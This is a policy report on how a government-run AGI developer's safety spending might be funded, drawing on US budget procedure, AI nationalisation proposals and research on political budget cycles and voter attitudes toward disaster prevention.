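# Elections, Budget Fights and Safety Spending at a Government-Run AGI Developer

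## What is a public AGI developer, and how would its safety work be paid for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any kind of mental work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, but one with some official standing comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that reports to Congress every year. MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology, reported that in November 2024 the commission described systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "Era of Super Intelligence". A US programme set up next year might therefore not have AGI in its name, even if it were building AGI.

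Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models today, but some people would like a government to build them instead or to take the companies over. A public AGI developer is an organisation that builds AGI, is owned, chartered or run by a government, and depends on elected officials for its money or leadership. This excludes private companies that sell models to the Pentagon, as well as the investor-owned AGI company that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed. The term is also narrower than "public AI", which Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, use for both publicly owned and run layers of the technology (data centres, data, models) and utility-style regulation of private firms.

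A public AGI developer's political sponsors are the officials it depends on, whether a president, ministers or the legislators who vote its money. They face voters every few years and eventually leave office, and in the United States they renew most agencies' funding annually. Much safety work takes money or time now and brings its benefits years later, often by preventing an accident. Would a developer that depends on political sponsors keep paying for this work?

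### The proposals

The commission made AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. It said Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" (The Washington Times, 2024), a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. The mechanism was closer to procurement than to government laboratories. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, meaning the power to sign deals lasting more than one budget year with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the work national priority. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy. The best-known proposal for a government AGI programme therefore did not say what it would cost.

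*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes an open, civilian national programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think a secret military project would lose public trust. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of US economic output a year, which they put at $100 billion in today's terms. Safety and security research is one of the main lines of work they would fund.

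A government could also take over companies that already exist. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue for doing this only if the companies fail in the market. They would split each company in two. The research and product side would become something like a national laboratory, under congressional oversight and with pay in line with the civil service. The computing side would run like a water or power utility, with local or regional owners charging ratepayers. Customers' fees would help to cover the data centres, while the research side, which includes most safety work, would presumably need money from Congress.

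Two things complicate the example. Schneier and Sanders reject AGI as a goal, calling it "fanciful and anti-social", so their laboratories would be public AGI developers only if Congress or the laboratories' managers pursued it anyway. The markets also have not rejected Anthropic, which held a record share sale, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). Other advocates of public ownership do not make their case depend on a crash. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that it is dangerous to leave so powerful a technology with a few rich owners.

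The most detailed proposal for a legal form is for a much smaller body. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research and development centre at the Commerce Department. At such a centre, an agency sets the goals and provides the money, while an outside organisation employs the staff and manages the work. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, run by the California Institute of Technology, is a well-known example. The federation favours this form because it helps with hiring. It says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and a contractor can compete for them.

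The National AI Laboratory would not build AGI. Training an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on the federation's figures, whereas evaluators can test existing models with a few million dollars' worth of computing a year. A prototype with dozens of staff would need a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. The proposal is still relevant to a public AGI developer for two reasons. A government that wanted its own AGI laboratory could use the same contractor-run form. And nearly all of this laboratory's work would be testing, security and measurement, with no product to sell, so it would depend on what the federation calls "consistent government support through appropriations" to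 survive.

### Owning a share without paying the bills

The public could instead own part of a developer. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill published in June 2026, would give the Treasury half of any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, so a firm with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury.

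Seven commissioners would vote those shares. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners' representatives on company boards would be legally protected if they put public safety ahead of profit. In Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Senator Sanders says the aim is to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

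The company would continue to pay for its training runs and safety staff out of sales and investment. Congress would not fund them, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing firm. A budget fight in Washington could therefore delay payments to citizens without stopping a safety evaluation. Politics would affect the company through its board, because elected officials choose the commissioners, who help choose the directors. Whether the company would count as a public AGI developer depends on how much the commissioners' votes determine who leads it.

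Milder forms of public ownership are also under discussion. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*) found no legal mechanism for giving Americans equity in the AI companies.

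None of this is law. In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) listed the Sanders bill, S. 4825, as a proposal and warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality. It also said the White House had released no details of its own equity talks as of July. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The nearest thing to a new federal institution is the president's Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders he named in October. As Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no statutory authority. Presidents can generally abolish such bodies without legislation, including those created by their predecessors.

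### What the safety money would buy

Long-horizon safety investment would begin with alignment research, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. It overlaps with interpretability, which means working out what is going on inside a model, and with control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Testers check, for instance, whether a carefully worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can get a model to help with a biological weapon, or whether someone has planted a hidden trigger in its training data. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned, from thieves and saboteurs. In monitoring after release, staff and automated systems watch what the model does, investigate incidents and, if necessary, switch it off.

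Reserved compute and delays are also easy to leave out of a budget. Reserved compute is a block of chips set aside for safety researchers, which managers would otherwise use to train the next model. If evaluators find something they do not understand in a finished model, the safe choice may be to delay its release for three months, during which the developer must still pay its staff and power bills.

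If a public developer spent Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year and set aside 5 per cent for safety, its safety budget would be $5 billion, nearly forty times the budget of the Software Engineering Institute. A three-month hold that idled the whole programme would cost up to $25 billion. Schneier and Sanders put the entire federal research portfolio at $200 billion, so the developer's budget would be half that size and hard to overlook in a budget debate. But it would not be large by industry standards. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

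### How the money would arrive

The US government's fiscal year 2029, for example, starts on October 1, 2028. A public developer would begin planning its budget for that year in the spring of 2027, about eighteen months ahead. That autumn, its parent department would send the plan to the president's budget office, which can cut it, raise it or move money between items. The president's request is due in Congress in early February 2028, but it is a proposal that Congress can ignore.

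Congress then deals with two kinds of law. An authorisation sets up a programme, gives it duties and may recommend a funding level, but it does not provide the money. In the Sanders bill, for example, sums from the fund would be "authorized to be appropriated", so a later Congress would still have to release them. An appropriation lets an agency spend, usually for one year. The House and Senate write twelve of these bills annually, and each needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If an appropriations bill gives the developer one lump sum, the developer's managers decide how to divide it between safety and the next training run. If it has a separate line for safety, Congress has made at least part of that choice.

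Congress often misses the October 1 deadline. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running for weeks or months, mostly at last year's level. Stopgaps generally bar new projects, so a developer that had planned to open an evaluation centre in October would have to wait. If Congress and the president cannot agree even on a stopgap, funding lapses and a shutdown follows. The law forbids agencies to spend money they do not have, except to protect life and property, and officials would have to decide which safety staff fell under those exceptions. A contractor-run laboratory could keep working until the money the government had already committed ran out.

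Parliamentary systems have fewer places for the budget process to stall. In Britain, the ministers who write the budget normally command a majority in the House of Commons, and a government that could not pass its spending plans would be expected to fall. The Treasury also sets departments' budgets several years at a time, and Parliament approves some money in advance, so Britain does not have American-style funding lapses. But a new government with a majority can rewrite those plans quickly.

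### Four routes from politics to safety work

1. Election timing. Sponsors may prefer spending that voters will notice before polling day. Economists call a change in spending, taxes or deficits tied to the election calendar a political budget cycle.

2. Yearly budgets. Congress can cut a safety programme outright, but it can also leave the programme on a stopgap for half a year, or provide the money too late for managers to hire anyone.

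3. Sponsors' deadlines. A president who has promised AGI by a certain date gives managers a reason to shorten tests. This is schedule pressure: pressure to meet a date or rate of output that leaves less time for testing, analysis or delay. One counterweight is an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with its own money and managers that owns the technical requirements and decides on any waivers.

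4. Changes of administration. New leaders can replace the head of the developer, rewrite its mission or drop work they associate with their predecessors. Arrangements that make this harder, such as the limits on firing commissioners in the Sanders bill, go by the name of insulation.

A presidential election, a continuing resolution and the start of a new presidential term can all fall in the same fiscal year. In the fiscal year 2029 example, the election is on November 7, 2028, five weeks into the budget year and quite possibly during a continuing resolution. The next presidential term begins on January 20, 2029, with more than eight months of the budget year left.

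## Do voters reward politicians for preventing disasters?

Political scientists argue that governments spend little on prevention because voters can see its cost more easily than its benefit. The cost appears in this year's budget, where opponents can attack it. The benefit is a flood that does less damage or an accident that never happens, and it may come after the politician who funded it has left office. To reward that politician, voters would have to work out what would have happened without the spending. Disaster relief is much easier to judge, because people who get a cheque after a storm know what they received and who sent it.

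Suppose a president approves a $100 million safety programme at a public AGI developer at the start of a four-year term. The developer's chance of a serious accident is 3% a year, and the programme will cut it to 1% from year five. The chance of at least one accident during the term is therefore about 11.5% with or without the programme. By the re-election vote in November of year four, the programme has cost $100 million but has not yet reduced the risk.

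In years five to eight, the chance of an accident falls from 11.5% to 3.9%. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the programme saves $200 million a year on average, so it pays for itself in six months. But the president in office has little to show voters, because there would probably have been no accident anyway. The programme prevents an accident in only seven or eight out of every 100 such terms, and nobody can tell which ones.

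The example applies to long-term safety investment, such as interpretability research that takes years to become useful. Some safety work produces results sooner. A test that catches a dangerous ability the week before a release helps the president who funded it, provided the developer discloses the result.

### Votes in 3,141 counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the idea using results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They covered the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska, which does not report votes by county. They used federal spending records to add up the disaster money each county received in the three years before each election. Relief meant payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness meant spending ahead of one, mostly on things like flood control and emergency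 planning. Figures for damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes came from a separate database.

They then ran a regression to estimate how the vote share of the president's party changed with each kind of spending, holding constant the disaster damage and the party's previous vote share in the county. The regression also included county and year fixed effects, so they were in effect comparing each county with itself at other elections, after removing the national swing. This accounts for the possibility that flood-prone counties vote differently from dry ones, but it can't rule out that something else changed in a county at the same time as its disaster money.

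Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The coefficient for preparedness was slightly negative (−0.136, against +0.454 for relief) and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

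Healy and Malhotra looked for reasons why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit was probably not the main reason. Voters also responded no more to large projects than to small ones. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which suggests that voters were not simply forgetting what happened early in the term.

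Disaster relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it went to state and local governments, for example to clear debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that kind of spending. So part of what looks like a preference for relief over preparedness may be a preference for direct payments, which safety work at an AGI developer would not provide.

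The paper's best-known estimate is that $1 of preparedness spending avoids about $15 of future damage. To get it, Healy and Malhotra ran a second regression, of disaster damage on the preparedness money a county had received over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Damage in the three years before an election averaged $47.0 billion for 1996, 2000 and 2004, so a 0.105% reduction is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase is $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.

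A levee lasts longer than one election cycle, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year. At those rates, each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds as much as the one before, and the savings over all future cycles add up to $15.35.

This estimate is rough. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27 per dollar, without counting uncertainty about the interest rate. It is also an average over past projects, and as Healy and Malhotra point out, the next project would probably do less good if the government had funded the most urgent ones first. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, gives a range of $4 to $15 based on expert estimates. Even the low figures would justify spending more. From 1985 to 2004, the federal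 government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra blamed this imbalance on the incentives that voters create, writing that "voters seem interested only in the cure".

### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra observed votes, not opinions. Researchers who have since asked Americans directly have found much more support for prevention.

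Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and asked them to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those given no extra information, the median respondent put 48% into preparedness. Telling a random third of the sample that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion raised the average allocation to preparedness by about $5 million, from $44 million. In a separate experiment, support for a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage was about 6.3 on a ten-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million. People who had lived through disasters did not favor preparedness more than others did, but patient people did.

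The 48% reported by Bechtel and Mannino looks like strong support for preparedness when compared with actual federal spending. By their own figures, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3% of the total. Bechtel and Mannino instead stressed that 48% is significantly less than half, and set out to explain why the public is lukewarm.

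Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, read it that way too. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using online panels with quotas and weights instead of random samples. In 2021, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with low trust in government also put prevention first. Before mentioning prevention or relief, the researchers asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief, so the support for prevention was probably not just a polite response to the question.

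To get closer to an actual vote, Gilens and colleagues described a governor running for re-election who had or had not increased disaster spending. They told respondents that the increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

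They also collected state ballot measures on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. These were actual votes on spending, including an $800 million measure in Texas. But the sample is small, and sponsors could choose when to hold the votes, some of which came soon after a disaster.

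Politicians may not know how much voters support preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, people who learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief wanted about six times as much spent on each. Yet the legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. They also reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

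### Why the findings differ

Both sets of results could be correct. In the governor experiment, the researchers told everyone what the governor had done about prevention, but hardly anyone knows this about the president in a presidential election. Healy and Malhotra found that federal preparedness spending, excluding the post-2001 grants to fire departments, came to between $0.53 and $1.59 per person over the three years before each election. Few voters probably noticed. Their result is good evidence that presidents got no reward for what they spent, but weak evidence about what would happen if a president spent a lot and talked about it.

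When researchers make people equally aware of both policies, the preference for relief tends to go away. In *Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment from Stony Brook University, Americans read about a fictional town facing a flood and rated either a relief policy or a prevention policy. They did not support relief more than prevention. But a survey leaves out most of what competes for a voter's attention in a real campaign, such as a recession, war or scandal.

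Voters may also doubt that prevention works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi, where severe floods happen almost every year, to choose between hypothetical candidates for parliament. Respondents gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Those who had seen preparedness work several times over the experiment's six rounds gave more credit for the effort itself.

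This makes me-too comparisons with AI difficult.

Malawian voters find out within a year or two whether a new drainage channel works, but the public might wait a decade to learn whether alignment research has worked, and might learn it only from an accident.

Even rational voters might not reward politicians for prevention. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. As Hartmann explains it, voters in the model also know less than politicians about whether prevention is necessary, and a corrupt politician can profit from prevention contracts, so a large prevention budget makes voters suspect corruption. Voters in the model know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

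A public AGI developer could face the same suspicion, since few voters can judge whether its $5 billion safety budget is necessary or a gift to contractors. There is little evidence that voters punish spending on prevention, though. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of how preparedness spending affects votes was too close to zero to count as a penalty, and respondents in the Gilens surveys did not find corruption a strong reason to prefer relief. Prevention probably wins or loses a president almost no votes. A president who cared about safety could therefore fund it with little electoral risk, but one who didn't would feel little pressure to start. And if legislators underrate their constituents' interest in prevention, they may cut it even when voters would have backed them for funding it.

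### Would voters notice AI safety work?

Flood defence has the advantage that floods are common. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95% of counties had a natural event that caused at least $50,000 in damage in the three years before a given election. Levees are also large and easy to see. Most safety work at an AGI developer would take place inside a laboratory, and a government could classify the results.

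AI itself, however, gets a lot of attention. In a Fox News poll reported in May, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a June poll of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted AI companies required to publish their safety-test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system (Verasight, 2026, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*).

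The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, covers the risks closest to those that long-horizon safety work addresses. Pollsters described to voters mandatory standards meant to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. Voters preferred these standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. About 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

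These polls are weak evidence about budgets. Pollsters asked about rules for private companies, which have no obvious cost to the respondent. They did not ask whether people would pay more tax for a government laboratory's safety research or vote against a president who cut it. Public Citizen, another advocacy group, lists a September 2025 Gallup finding that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That is some evidence that people would accept delays, although respondents did not have to choose between AI safety and, say, hospitals.

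Voters also have more immediate worries. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. A sponsor might conclude from this that lowering power bills would win more votes than funding an interpretability team.

Trust is another problem, especially if Hartmann is right that people reward prevention when they believe it works. The same RealClearPolling article reports that only 36% of voters were confident in 2026 that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Confidence also seems to depend on party. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. Change Research's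 *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* found a large gap on natural disasters, with 63% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats confident in federal preparedness. Under a Republican president, many Democrats would presumably doubt a federal laboratory's safety claims whatever its engineers had done, and many Republicans would do the same under a Democratic president.

A serious AI accident would change the politics, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina, Californians passed a $4.1 billion flood-control bond with 64% of the vote, though most of the money was for levees far from the big cities. But attention can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents listed repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys asked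 different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller.

Governments can also make prevention visible without waiting for a disaster. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra warn that they could not control for other differences between the counties. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had helped to limit the damage.

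Airport security after the September 11 attacks is the best-known case of politicians spending heavily on prevention, and passengers see it every time they fly. Healy and Malhotra suspect airport security may even get too much attention. At a public AGI developer, a sponsor who wanted credit for safety would have similar reasons to favour what the public can see, such as a published test report or a publicised delay to a release. Alignment research and reserved compute would be harder to show voters.

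## Do government budgets follow the election calendar?

A sponsor who prefers spending that voters can see has the most reason to favor it shortly before an election. If sponsors do this, a public AGI developer's safety budget might shrink every second or fourth year and recover afterwards. Economists have studied political budget cycles for about fifty years, mostly in the budgets of whole countries and cities. Judging by their studies, elections in long-established democracies probably change total spending very little. Elections may change what governments buy, but findings conflict on whether long-term investment gains or loses.

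### Why a government might spend differently before a vote

*Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) traces this research to a 1975 model of election-year economic policy by the economist William Nordhaus. In the model, a government can lower unemployment for a while if it accepts higher inflation, and voters judge it mostly on recent conditions. Economists call the pattern a political business cycle because it concerns jobs and inflation across the whole economy.

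Suppose inflation is 2% and stays steady when unemployment is 5%. Each point of unemployment below 5% adds half a point to inflation, and each point above subtracts half a point. Suppose also that people expect next year's inflation to match this year's. In the election year, the government spends more and unemployment falls to 3%. Inflation rises to 3%, but voters are pleased about the jobs. After the vote everyone expects 3% inflation, so the government has to let unemployment rise to 7% for a year to bring inflation back to 2%. Average unemployment over the two years is still 5%, so the country has gained nothing, but the election fell in the year when unemployment was low. The government can repeat this four years later as long as voters do not learn.

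Nordhaus's model does not treat safety spending differently from other spending. A safety budget might rise a little with other spending before an election and fall with it when the government cools the economy afterwards. But a president who wanted to create jobs quickly would be unlikely to choose alignment research, which employs few people and takes months to staff, so the cuts after the election are probably the bigger danger.

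Many economists doubted that voters would keep being fooled this way. *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1990) showed that a cycle in taxes and spending could arise even if voters reason correctly, because leaders use it to signal that they are competent.

In a simplified example, two governments each collect $100 billion in taxes. The competent one can turn it into $110 billion worth of services and investment, and the incompetent one into $100 billion worth. Both would like to put $20 billion into investment that voters will not see until after the election, which would leave the competent government with $90 billion of visible services and the incompetent one with $80 billion. Voters want the competent government, because competence lasts into the next term, but they can only see the services. The incompetent government could therefore cut its investment to $10 billion, provide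 $90 billion of services and appear competent.

To prevent this, the competent government also cuts its investment to $10 billion and provides $100 billion of services. The incompetent one could match that only by investing nothing. If it is unwilling to do so, voters can tell the two apart, but only because the competent government has halved its investment.

Alignment research at a public AGI developer would be in the same position as the investment in this example. A president who wanted to look competent might move money from alignment research to a product launch or a well-publicised safety test without changing the developer's total budget. Nordhaus's model implies that the safety budget moves with the total, while Rogoff's implies that it could fall even when the total is flat or rising.

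Other economists think governments use election-year money to reward particular places or groups. Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, argue that infrastructure suits this purpose because a project has a location and people nearby notice it. If they are right, a new data centre in a contested state might attract funding before an election, even though it is a long-term investment. The safety research run on its chips would not have the same local appeal.

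### Does total spending rise?

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Adi Brender and Allan Drazen, in *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies* (2005). Like other researchers, they found that deficits grew around elections in a large group of countries, but the pattern disappeared when they left out new democracies. Among new democracies, it held across different levels of economic development and different electoral systems.

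One likely reason is that voters in old democracies have seen leaders loosen the budget before past elections. *Political Budget Cycles* (Cazals and Mandon, 2016) cites studies that found voters in the United States, Israel and Colombian cities were less likely to re-elect leaders who did this. Other studies found that Brazilian mayors and Argentine governors benefited from it.

Philips, and separately Cazals and Mandon, carried out meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier regressions. The original studies measured spending in different ways, so the researchers converted each result into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely elections and budgets move together after controlling for the regression's other variables. The formula is r = t / √(t² + df), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations.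 With 1,600 observations, a result that just reaches the usual level of statistical significance (t = 2) has a partial correlation of 0.05.

Philips collected 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. The average partial correlation was about 0.05 for spending and −0.11 for the fiscal balance, which is revenue minus spending. So governments spent slightly more in election years and ran somewhat larger deficits. Economists often treat a partial correlation as small if its size is below 0.10, and one of 0.05 means that election timing explained about 0.25% (0.05 squared) of the variation in spending that the other variables had not already explained.

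Cazals and Mandon collected 1,726 regressions from 57 cross-country studies and could use 1,331 of them. They suspected that researchers were more likely to report results that showed a cycle, partly because the t-values bunched around 2. To test this, they regressed each partial correlation on its standard error. If researchers reported everything, the average effect would be the same in imprecise studies as in precise ones, so larger effects in imprecise studies are a sign of selective reporting. The intercept estimates the effect in a perfectly precise study.

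The intercept, which estimates the true effect, was between 0.021 and 0.033, depending on the method. This was statistically significant but even smaller than Philips's average. The slope, which measures selective reporting, was between 0.64 and 0.92. For a study with a standard error of 0.05, about the average in Philips's collection, selective reporting would therefore add 0.03 to 0.05 to the published result, about as much as the true effect or more. Cazals and Mandon concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets before elections, but that researchers exaggerate how much.

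Mandon and Cazals withdrew much of even this conclusion when a journal published their work three years later. *Political Budget Cycles* (2019) used 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found "little, if any, systematic evidence" that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They were much more confident that researchers report results selectively.

Philips also found selective reporting, but the cycle he found remained after he corrected for it. His results may differ from Mandon and Cazals's partly because about 38% of his estimates came from city or state elections, where he found stronger spending cycles. Mandon and Cazals focused on national leaders, who would fund a public AGI developer. In the 2016 version of their paper, they also found that the effect nearly disappeared in established democracies, in line with Brender and Drazen. They found no difference between presidential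 and parliamentary systems.

Recent European results are harder to dismiss. Afonso and colleagues used quarterly data for the 27 EU countries from 2000 to 2024, with fixed effects for each country and quarter and controls for growth, unemployment and debt. In the year up to an election, government spending other than debt interest rose by 0.49 percentage points of GDP more than it otherwise would have, or about 1.1% of such spending. Revenue did not change significantly.

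Newer democracies probably account for some of this. Eleven of the 27 countries were communist until around 1990, and most of those had not yet joined the EU in 2000. The estimated election effect was about 1.5 points of GDP for countries outside the EU and 0.4 points for members. The use of quarterly data may also contribute, since Philips found that studies using quarterly or monthly figures tended to detect larger spending cycles than those using annual ones. Still, 0.4 points of GDP is a lot of money, and most observations in the EU sample come from countries that were already members.

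Afonso and colleagues found that spending rose before regular elections, but they found no significant increase before early elections, which often follow the collapse of a government and leave ministers too little time to change the budget. American federal elections come on fixed dates, so a president and Congress would have time to plan.

### Does investment gain or lose?

Governments can move money within a budget even if the total barely changes. *Political Budget Cycles in U.S. Municipalities* (Bee and Moulton, 2015) found a small shift of this kind in 268 American cities between 1970 and 2004. Total spending and taxes were no different in election years, but cities employed 0.7% more people, including more police, teachers and sanitation workers. Voters are likely to notice police patrols and rubbish collection.

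Several studies support Rogoff's prediction that governments fund this kind of visible spending by cutting investment. Katsimi and Sarantides (2012), as summarised by Afonso and colleagues, studied 19 high-income countries from 1972 to 1999 and found that around elections governments moved money from public investment to current spending, such as wages, benefits and subsidies. Cazals and Mandon's 2016 meta-analysis found the same shift across national governments and cites a 2009 study by Clémence Vergne that found it in developing countries.

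Philips found no clear sign that governments shift money from capital to current spending before elections. His estimates for capital spending, current spending and a mixed category that included defence, agriculture and media were all statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the capital estimate was slightly larger than the current one. The strongest cycle was in grants from one level of government to another. His collection mixes national and local governments, though, and Cazals and Mandon note that city and state leaders often do the opposite of national ones and build more before elections, because they can choose which neighbourhoods benefit.

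In the EU study, investment rose before elections even at the national level. The table below gives each item's average share of GDP in non-election years and its estimated rise in the year before a vote. The last column divides the rise by the average share to show each item's relative growth.

| Type of spending | Share of GDP, non-election years | Rise before an election (points of GDP) | Rise relative to normal size |
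| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public employees' pay | 11.01% | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| Purchases of goods and services | 6.10% | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| Public investment | 3.81% | 0.094 | 2.5% |
| Benefits, subsidies and other non-interest spending | 22.22% | 0.287 | 1.3% |

Benefits and subsidies grew most in absolute terms, but investment grew fastest relative to its size, which is the reverse of what Rogoff's model implies. Investment also began to rise at least eighteen months before the vote, perhaps so that projects would be finished by then. This fits the idea that leaders use construction to win support in particular places.

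The investment result is fairly fragile. It is significant only at the 10% level, and it loses significance when Afonso and colleagues measure changes from one quarter to the next instead of over a year. In countries with debts above 90% of GDP, the estimated election effect on investment is close to zero, and US federal debt is well above that level. The American government is not bound by EU budget rules and does not depend on EU investment funds, so the European results may not apply to it, whether they show an effect or not.

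Maintenance might be a better comparison than new investment for safety work such as monitoring a released model and keeping its security up to date. None of these studies separates maintenance from other spending. National accounts generally count routine repairs as purchases, along with electricity and office supplies, and major renovations as investment. A government could therefore neglect routine bridge repairs before every election without any visible change in the categories that economists usually study.

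### What happens to military budgets?

Defence resembles safety work more than most public spending does. It is supposed to prevent harm, its benefits are hard to see in peacetime, and a national government pays for it. Klomp (2023), in *Political budget cycles in military expenditures*, points out that security policy brings costs now and benefits later, which gives leaders a reason to underinvest when an election is near. They could spend the savings on welfare, which voters tend to value more. But leaders of a country with a large arms industry can use defence contracts to create jobs before a vote.

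Klomp collected 207 estimates from 31 studies. About 25% showed a statistically significant fall in military spending around elections, and just under 19% showed a significant rise. Together, without adjusting for differences between the studies, the estimates showed no reliable effect. When he controlled for those differences, he found a weak negative effect, with a partial correlation of about −0.004. That is several times smaller than even Cazals and Mandon's corrected estimate for budgets as a whole, and it was significant only at the 10% level in his main regression.

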